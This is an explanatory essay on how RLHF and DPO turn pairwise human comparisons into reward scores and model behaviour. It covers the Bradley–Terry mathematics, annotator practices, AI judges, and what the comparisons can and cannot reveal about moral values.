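# What Preference-Based Fine-Tuning Learns About Human Values

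## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and where do values enter it?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers use them to train for qualities that people can recognise more easily than define, such as clarity, tact or harmlessness. Much of the literature describes the aim as aligning models with "human preferences" or "human values", as if they were the same thing.

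Suppose a woman writes that her father has dementia and keeps asking when her mother, who died last year, will be home. She asks what to tell him. One response advises gently telling him the truth every time he asks, because he has a right to know. Another advises not correcting him and asking him for a story about his wife, because otherwise he will learn of her death as if for the first time, several times a day. An annotator, the person who marks which response is better, picks the comforting response over the candid one. This adds one preference pair to the dataset, consisting of the prompt and the two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

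The pair doesn't record the annotator's reason for choosing one response over the other. The annotator may believe that sparing someone pain matters more than candour, or that candour nearly always matters more and dementia is the exception. They may also have rejected the candid response just because it sounded preachy.

### From a click to a trained model

The pair arrives late in the process. A developer first pretrains a network to predict the next fragment of text; the Chinese company DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion such fragments for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A pretrained model can continue the daughter's message in most of the ways people have written about such things, including callous ones. The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example responses. For InstructGPT, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions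 with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and paid contractors to write the examples. This is expensive and requires someone who can write the right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that tone, politeness or harmlessness is hard to capture in a single correct response, but people can often compare two candidates quite easily.

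So the developer has the SFT model write several responses to each new prompt and asks annotators to compare them. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A ranking leaves out much of what the annotator thought, and common practice discards more. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early account of the method at the AI company Anthropic, annotators marked on a scale how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers then discarded every comparison at the weakest setting and counted all the others equally. Under that rule, an annotator's judgment on the dementia question is dropped if they were torn, and otherwise counts the same whether they were certain or leaned moderately.

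The pairs then train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training on the dementia pair slightly raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. Whether the model learns to reward kindness, warm wording, questions about old memories or just length depends on what the pair has in common with tens of thousands of others.

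In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator reads these responses. The developer also subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

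DPO, which the same paper introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It trains directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy, and the updates are largest for pairs that the current model orders wrongly. The increase in a response's probability over the reference serves as its score, which is why people speak of DPO's implicit reward. DPO greatly simplifies the engineering, but it adds no information about the annotator, because its input, like RLHF's, is which response won.

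The comparison format is older than chatbots, and it hardly changed between 2017 and 2023, even as the material being judged went from simulated robots' movements to advice for users. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, then trained agents on a reward function fitted to the contractors' choices. The contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, yet about an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to a broad range of written requests, and their annotators preferred a model of 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The same year Bai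 and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and, in the project's last phase, retrained their models roughly every week on new comparisons. DPO followed in 2023 and was tested on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Preferences, values and commitments

A preference, as these datasets record it, is one choice between two particular texts. A value is a standard that guides a person's judgements across many situations, such as honesty or fairness. A moral commitment is a value that a person holds for a reason and would keep to even when it put them at a disadvantage. If an annotator favours a gentle response over a candid one when a friend asks about a bad manuscript, and again when a patient asks about a poor prognosis, then kindness over candour may be a value of theirs. To find out whether it is a commitment, someone would have to ask for the annotator's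 reason and see whether they still chose kindness when candour was easier or better paid. The annotation task doesn't test this, because choosing either response takes the same effort and earns the same pay.

Economists have long worried about inferring what lies behind people's choices from the choices themselves. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, an annotator can enjoy a flattering response and wish they didn't. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". They cited the philosopher Iason Gabriel,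 who distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment.

The case for the method has to be that people's values produce a pattern in their choices. Someone who cares about honesty will choose the honest response more often than chance, and a reward model may learn this from enough pairs even though no single pair reveals it. There is some evidence for this. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model fitted to their workers' choices on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it chose the intended response 86% of the time. Another group had reported an average of 75% for people.

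However, the reward model was confidently wrong on three comparisons, all of which involved honesty. In the worst, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The better response admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The worse one gives a polished explanation with errors, such as the claim that there are 270 electors in all (270 is the number needed to win). The reward model scored the polished explanation far higher. Bai and colleagues note that their own researchers wrote that response, so it may have looked unlike anything in the training data. That is a reasonable explanation, but this is also the kind of case in which a response can show the usual surface signs of a value without having the value itself, and the score followed the surface signs.

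### Where values can enter

Values can enter at six points: the prompts, the responses being compared, the instructions to annotators, the annotators themselves, the base model (the model a stage of training starts from) and the algorithm.

The prompts determine which questions the training data covers. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waitlist initially seeded with its own employees. Over 96% of the data was in English, and nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate some text, such as a short story. Annotators also flagged outputs that expressed a moral judgement, but this flag, like most of the others, was too rare to compare models statistically. A model trained on such data will still answer the daughter, but it will have learned how to respond mostly from other kinds of request.

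The responses on offer limit what a choice can express. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. If both responses to the daughter had recommended the comforting fiction, an annotator who objects to lying could not have expressed that objection by choosing between them. It also matters who writes the responses. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of building safety pairs for DPO, one in which a person wrote the chosen refusal and one in which the model produced it under a special instruction. The human refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other skills, so the developers used the model's own. This was a sensible engineering decision, and it made the model's existing way of refusing the standard.

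The instructions given to annotators reflect the developer's priorities. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also asked annotators to reward epistemic humility, which they suspect is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though they told them that "lying isn't helpful". Companies seldom publish such instructions, and Lambert describes the path from written specification to data to model behaviour as largely unaudited.

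Values also enter through the people who label the data. About 40 contractors produced the InstructGPT data, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia who had passed a screening test. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in most cases only one of them judged a given comparison. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were selecting which workers to keep, they found that roughly 20 had supplied about 80% of the data, and that agreement between workers and the company's researchers averaged only about 63%. Some of that disagreement is surely due to carelessness and some may be moral, but a single label is not enough to tell them apart.

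Values enter through the base model in three ways. In standard RLHF, it writes the responses that annotators compare, it provides the starting point for the reward model, and the drift penalty pulls the model being trained towards a frozen copy of it. Values also enter through the algorithm. Someone chooses the strength of the penalty, which limits how far the comparisons can move the model, however many there are. The reward model must also combine honesty, kindness, tone, format and length into one score, so it trades honesty off against tone even if nobody chose how much weight each should get.

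### Who compares the responses now

Preference training is now one of several training stages. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, or with answers graded against a rubric (a written list of criteria), as a standard part of training. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA runs RLHF after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and on software engineering, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. Programs can check a proof or a piece of code. Comparisons are used for much of what remains, such as the advice to the daughter.

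AI models now do much of the comparing in developers' published recipes, though the share varies widely. NVIDIA still starts with human judgments. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment of two responses, on human comparisons from two collections plus synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that data. Its judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, learns from the human choices and then compares every pair of sampled responses to each prompt, making far more comparisons than the humans did.

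Other developers use no human comparisons at this step. For the Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored several candidate responses; the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the scores differed by at least two points, and dropped pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO data built without judging each pair. Each pair combines reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, and the larger, stronger model's text is always the chosen response. Any values in these pairs are whatever distinguishes the larger model's writing from the smaller one's.

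DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model too. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the network that writes the responses also grades them against rubrics, and the company reports needing "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Models also increasingly generate the examples used for imitation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for instance, describes chat data refreshed with responses from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models.

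An AI judge is cheap and doesn't tire, but it isn't neutral. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open preference datasets, found that GPT-4 sometimes gave the chosen and rejected responses in the UltraFeedback dataset the same score, which made the choice between them arbitrary. Rubrics make the criteria explicit, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that using them creates a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier. A judge model's verdict on the dementia pair would also indirectly reflect the prompts, instructions and annotators that its developers used, which are usually undocumented.

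It is hard to tell how far AI comparisons have replaced human ones at the leading companies. According to Lambert, the exact balance in the latest models is unknown. He writes that professional workforces still generate the preference datasets for the most popular models, while many newer teams skip human data because it can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

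## What can be recovered mathematically from pairwise comparisons?

Each preference pair supplies one fact: which of two responses won. Reward models and DPO both turn many such facts into scores, and both rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams and chess players. Give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The model assumes that response A beats response B with probability

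$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\succ$ means "beats", and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and each additional point of difference multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7.

Suppose we add a third response to the example of the daughter whose father has dementia. A advises asking him for a story about his wife, B advises telling him the truth once and then changing the subject, and C advises telling him the truth every time. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 88%, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and 7.3 to 1, which correspond to score gaps of 1 and 2. Setting C's score to 0 gives B a score of 2 and A a score of 3. The gap between A and C is 3, so the model predicts that A would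 beat C about 95% of the time, even if nobody ever compared them. Predictions like this let a reward model learn from a small fraction of the possible comparisons, but annotators might not behave as the model assumes.

In practice nobody works the scores out from percentages, because most pairs receive only one judgement. Training adjusts a network to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

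where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points, 0.69 when the two are level and 3.05 when the chosen response trails by three. Each pair pushes the scores apart with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, so surprising choices move the scores most. If annotators compare A with B a hundred times and A wins 73, the scores settle at a gap of 1. There, 73 pushes of 0.27 in one direction balance 27 pushes of 0.73 in the other.

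### Scores have no zero

The scores (3, 2, 0) fit these comparisons as well as (103, 102, 100), because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant added to the scores can differ from one prompt to the next. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions predict the same choices. A trained network gives every response a definite score, and some developers shift the scores to average zero, but the comparisons don't determine the scores' overall level.

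This matters especially for moral questions. An annotator who thinks all three pieces of advice are fine can make the same choices as one who thinks all three are wrong, so comparisons can show which of two responses is worse without showing whether either is acceptable. They also can't show whether A is a better answer to the daughter than some sonnet is to a request for one.

### When no set of scores fits

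Scores put responses in a single order, so they can't represent circular preferences. Suppose an annotator judges each pair on kindness, honesty or clarity, whichever comes to mind, and each is equally likely. From best to worst, the responses rank A, B, C on kindness; B, C, A on honesty; and C, A, B on clarity. A beats B on kindness and clarity, so the annotator picks A over B two-thirds of the time. By the same reasoning, they pick B over C and C over A equally often.

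If a dataset has equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. This is because the three score gaps around the circle must add up to zero, and the three pairs influence the fit equally. The annotator leaned clearly one way in every comparison and had an intelligible way of judging, but the fitted model predicts no preference. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

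Changing which pairs appear in the dataset changes the result, but doesn't necessarily improve it. If nobody compares C with A, the scores fit the remaining pairs perfectly, with A leading B by 0.69 and B leading C by 0.69. The model then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although the annotator usually prefers C. If comparisons of C with A are a tenth as common as comparisons of each other pair, the model still predicts that A wins about 74% of the time.

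Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general account of such cases. They don't assume that annotators have scores in their heads. They start from the data, a distribution $P$ over triplets of a prompt, a winner and a loser. For any two responses $u$ and $v$, they define the conditional preference distribution

$$\omega_P(u\succ v\mid x)=\frac{P(x,u,v)}{P(x,u,v)+P(x,v,u)}.$$

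This is the share of comparisons between $u$ and $v$ that $u$ won. Together, these shares contain all the information about preferences that the comparisons hold, whatever process produced them. In the circular example, there are three shares, each equal to two-thirds.

A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce this distribution exactly if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{P(x,u,v)}{P(x,v,u)}=\frac{h(x,u)}{h(x,v)}$$

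for every pair in the data. The odds in each comparison have to be a ratio of two numbers, one belonging to each response, and the score is then the logarithm of $h$. A quick check follows from this. Multiply the odds around any loop of comparisons and the $h$'s cancel, so the product must be 1. In the circular example it is $2\times2\times2=8$.

Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition to how the pairs were built. If the winner and the loser are independent draws from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, the model fits exactly, and the score is $\log(p_+/p_-)$. The Instella-MoE recipe comes close to this design, because a large model always writes the chosen text and a small one writes the rejected text. The score then measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write the text, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the scores track anyone's values.

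Pairs in which someone edits the rejected response to produce the chosen one break this independence, and the paper treats them as a warning sign. They aren't proof of a bad fit, because independence is sufficient for scores to exist but not necessary. The warning is still a problem for anyone studying values, because careful editing is an obvious way to make two responses differ in honesty and little else.

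When the condition fails, training still produces scores. The paper shows that the loss splits into a constant and an average distance:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=C+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{u,v\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega_P(u\succ v\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,u)-r(x,v))\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they match. $\tilde P$ is how often the dataset compares each pair, regardless of which response won, and $Z$ is a constant that depends only on the data. Training therefore finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the annotators' choices, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often. These scores depend on both the annotators and whoever chose which responses to compare.

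The researchers checked this with simulated comparisons among 16 items. They built two datasets with the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, which could reproduce only the first dataset exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the best-fitting scores in both. The predicted win probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average in the first dataset and by 6.6 in the second. The theory implies that part of the second error would remain however much data they added.

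### How much a limited dataset can settle

Even if exact scores exist, a finite dataset may not be enough to determine them. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that govern how well training does, one of which is the margin, the true difference between two responses' scores. An error smaller than the margin can't reverse the order of the responses, so pairs with close scores are the easiest to get wrong.

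The other is connectivity. For any two candidate score functions, we can divide how much their score gaps differ on the pairs in the dataset by how much the functions differ on the responses we want to rank. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. When it is near zero, two functions can have almost the same gaps on the training pairs and still rank those responses differently. For example, a dataset might compare gentle answers with harsh ones, and honest answers with dishonest ones, but hardly ever a gentle evasion with a harsh truth. The ranking of answers to the daughter would then depend mostly on how the network extrapolates.

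To see whether this matters with real data, the researchers trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four models on responses from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, and treated a separate reward model's labels as correct.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
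| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest margins but beat both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers attribute this to connectivity, since those two datasets concentrate on safety while UltraFeedback covers general requests. That seems right, but the comparison covers only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. If the explanation holds, a reward model trained on general requests should likewise have little relevant training data for scoring answers to a moral dilemma, though the paper doesn't test this.

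### From scores to a policy, and back

Scores affect users only through what the trained model writes. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the penalty for drifting from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

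Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from this objective. For a single prompt, the divergence is just the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit into one average:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and changing the sign turns this into a minimisation:

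$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big].$$

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy according to the scores:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and is unrelated to the constant $Z$ in the previous formula. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

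Researchers knew this result before DPO, but it was hard to use, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible response. DPO gets around the problem by solving for the score instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one score from another. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. So drop the last term and replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $\hat r$ in place of the score:

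$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The implicit reward has the same ambiguity as an explicit one. Adding any amount $f(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears both in the numerator of $\pi^*$ and in $Z(x)$, and so cancels. The implicit reward is zero for responses that have kept their original probability, but this zero point is set by the rule that probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function in each equivalent family satisfies that rule, and DPO picks that one. A positive implicit reward therefore means only that a response has become more likely, and annotators may still find it unacceptable. The loss can even fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's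 probability falls by a larger factor.

RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution, but in practice they can produce different policies. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can work better when data are scarce or the Bradley–Terry assumption is doubtful, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy network is flexible enough to capture the preferences directly.

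### What beta does to a modest preference

The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how a gap between scores turns into behaviour:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta}.$$

If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, the inferred reward gap is 1. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default, and at that setting a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the reference policy was equally likely to write A or B, the best policy writes A more than 99.99% of the times that it writes either. With $\beta=1$, the odds would grow only by a factor of 2.7, and the policy would reproduce the annotators' 73–27 split.

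So a model that almost always recommends the comforting answer may have learned from annotators who only moderately preferred it. How strongly the model favors an answer depends on both the annotators and $\beta$, which the developer sets. The figure of 22,000 is less dramatic than it sounds because it applies to whole responses. Over a response of 200 tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time), it amounts to about 5% per token. Training also usually stops short of the best policy.

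Readers comparing papers should check how each defines $\beta$, because some define it the other way round. Liu and colleagues use both definitions in one survey. In their account of DPO, $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. In their discussion of annotators, $\beta$ multiplies the score gap, as in $\sigma(\beta(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)))$, and measures how reliable an annotator is, so a larger $\beta$ makes choices follow the scores more strictly.

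### Does a larger gap mean a stronger preference?

The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap between two responses' scores from how consistently annotators choose one over the other, not from how strongly they prefer it. If 99% of annotators choose the version of an answer without a typo, the gap is 4.6. If 60% choose a comforting answer over a candid one, the gap is 0.4, even though the annotators may care a great deal about that choice and hardly at all about the typo.

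The difference matters most when values conflict. Suppose that, other things being equal, annotators choose the kinder of two responses 95% of the time and the more honest one 73% of the time. A score that adds the two qualities gives about three points for kindness and one for honesty. It puts a kind falsehood two points above a harsh truth and predicts that annotators would choose the falsehood 88% of the time. But annotators may have chosen the less honest response 27% of the time because factual errors are hard to spot, as in the polished but wrong explanation of American elections. The reward model would then give kindness more weight than honesty because kindness is easier to see.

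Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) argue in *ResponseRank* that a choice between two items conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength. Typical datasets make this worse by recording only one judgement per pair. A model that fitted such labels perfectly would push the gap between the two items' scores towards infinity, because the winner of each pair has won 100% of that pair's comparisons.

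They nevertheless argue that ordinary reward models capture some information about how strong preferences are. Larger gaps between scores correspond to more predictable choices, and the standard loss is lower when the predicted probabilities are accurate, so training pushes the sizes of the gaps, as well as their signs, toward the right values. The network also has to give similar responses similar scores. If A beats B, and C is nearly identical to B, then A should beat C by about as much. This smoothness keeps the gaps finite and lets comparisons of different pairs substitute for repeated comparisons of one pair.

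Their evidence comes from simulations in which they knew the true utilities. They measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned utility gaps. For ordinary Bradley–Terry models, it was reliably above zero, even when the simulated annotators never made mistakes. Without mistakes, how often one item beat another carried no information about the strength of the preference, so the model must have learned about strength by generalising across items. This supports the argument, though real moral judgements may not vary as smoothly as simulated utilities.

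ResponseRank supplements pairwise comparisons with an outside signal of preference strength. It sorts the comparisons into groups within which the signal should be meaningful, such as one annotator's judgements. It then ranks the comparisons in each group by apparent strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in reward between the two responses. When a group contains only one comparison, the loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

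Kaufmann's team tried three signals on MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers with four judgements per pair. Agreement among the four annotators worked best, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the standard method. Using the annotators' own ratings of a preference as "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times, which the team had considered especially promising, performed poorly, perhaps because they included time spent answering other questions.

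These results only partly address the worry about strength. Agreement among annotators measures consistency, and self-reports, the signal closest to felt strength, hardly helped. The researchers suggest that the self-reports are noisy and that too few of the rankings could use them. The benchmark also only checks whether a reward model picks the right response. Real datasets contain no true utilities, so nobody can check the learned gaps against how strongly people feel.

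### What is the annotator judging?

The argument so far assumes that annotators respond to some quality of the text in front of them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) question this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, starting from tasks in which an agent takes many steps. For such tasks, researchers usually assume that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the reward each collects.

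Suppose an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. A path that takes two steps towards the goal and one that takes two steps away from it both collect −2. If people choose by summed reward, as is usually assumed, they should be equally likely to choose either path, but most people would prefer the first. Knox's team explain this by regret, the amount by which a path falls short of the best possible behaviour. The first path has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. In earlier work with human annotators, the same group found that regret predicted choices better than summed reward did.

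If people judge by regret, a reward model fitted to their choices learns something other than reward. It approximates the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the total from acting perfectly throughout. The advantage is zero for the best available action and negative for all others.

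With a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next response. Developers train a score on single responses and then maximise it one response at a time, ignoring later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this is odd if the score is a reward, since rewards are supposed to add up over a whole task, but makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the expected effects on later rewards. The algorithm is the same either way, but the meaning of the score changes. For example, an annotator might prefer a response that asks the daughter how her father usually reacts to bad news. The question does little for her by itself, but it scores well because the annotator expects it to improve the rest of the conversation. The score therefore mixes the annotator's values with their beliefs about consequences.

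How the scores are interpreted also affects what a developer can safely do with them. The lack of a fixed zero does no harm when a policy maximises the score of one response at a time, but it matters when scores are summed over tasks of varying length. The paper shows that adding an arbitrary constant to the scores can then make an agent seek or avoid the end of a task. By the same logic, adding a point to every response's score would favour longer conversations, although the comparisons give no reason to prefer them.

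The paper's experiments use simulated preferences in small grid worlds, and its part about language models reinterprets existing methods without a new test. Judging by regret also requires annotators to have some idea of the best continuation, which is hard when the subject is dementia care. The researchers say that regret doesn't describe all human preferences.

The score can also be interpreted in terms of probability. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an annotator has an implicit distribution $p^*$ over responses, which gives more probability to those they favour. The annotator picks A over B with probability $p^*(A)/(p^*(A)+p^*(B))$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $e^{r}$ replaced by $p^*$. The paper proves that, with enough varied comparisons, the learned reward equals $\log p^*$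 plus a constant. On this view, a reward model describes how often the annotator would like to see each response, and a developer could sample from that distribution instead of searching for the response with the highest score. This interpretation treats everyone who labelled the data as a single annotator, a simplification that fails when people disagree.

This reading favors short texts. Any particular long text is less probable than a typical short one, because its probability is a product of more factors. The researchers simulated an annotator whose implicit distribution came from a model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the formula, this annotator preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time. The researchers consider this unrealistic and suggest correcting for length, which means assuming a different rule of choice.

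Conclusions about a model trained with DPO depend on such assumptions about how annotators choose. If annotators choose according to $p^*$, Dumoulin and colleagues show that DPO converges to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot(p^*)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, that is the reference policy multiplied by the tenth power of the annotators' distribution, which greatly exaggerates their preferences. If annotators instead respond to how much a text improves on what the reference model would have written, and their choices follow DPO's own formula, DPO recovers $p^*$ exactly. Both accounts can predict the same choice probabilities for every pair, so more comparisons of this kind could not show whether the trained policy matches what the annotators want or exaggerates it.

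## Can people with different moral commitments make the same choices?

Suppose three annotators label the same five preference pairs. Ruth never accepts deception. Omar picks whichever response will do the least harm. Petra likes a careful, polite tone and pays little attention to anything else.

| User's question | All three choose a response that | All three reject a response that |
|---|---|---|
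| Is my short story ready to send out? | praises the dialogue and explains why the ending is confusing | falsely says magazines no longer take beginners' work, and calls the story a waste of paper |
| Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner? | warns about bleeding and suggests calling a pharmacist | says it's perfectly safe and tells the user to stop fussing |
| Can my landlord keep my deposit? | explains that it depends on the lease and local law | invents a law that lets landlords keep it, and calls the user naive |
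| My phone gets very hot. Is there a recall? | confirms the recall and explains how to return the phone | denies the recall and blames the user |
| Is it normal to miss my dog after a year? | says that many people do | claims that healthy people get over a pet in a week, and tells the user to grow up |

In every pair the honest response is also the kinder and more polite one. Ruth rejects the other response because it contains a lie, Omar because it could hurt someone, and Petra because it is rude. Their labels are identical, so training on Ruth's labels produces the same model as training on Omar's or Petra's.

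The sixth prompt comes from a man whose brother has died after a car crash. Their mother, who is 88 and frail, keeps asking whether he suffered, and he did, for about an hour. The man asks what to tell her. This time there are three responses. The first plainly advises him to tell her the truth in a few words. The second curtly advises him to say that his brother died at once, because the truth can do her no good. The third, which is long and gracious, suggests saying that nobody knows and offering to send for the hospital's report. It is untrue that nobody knows, and the report would give her every detail. Ruth picks the truth, Omar the merciful lie and Petra the gracious evasion.

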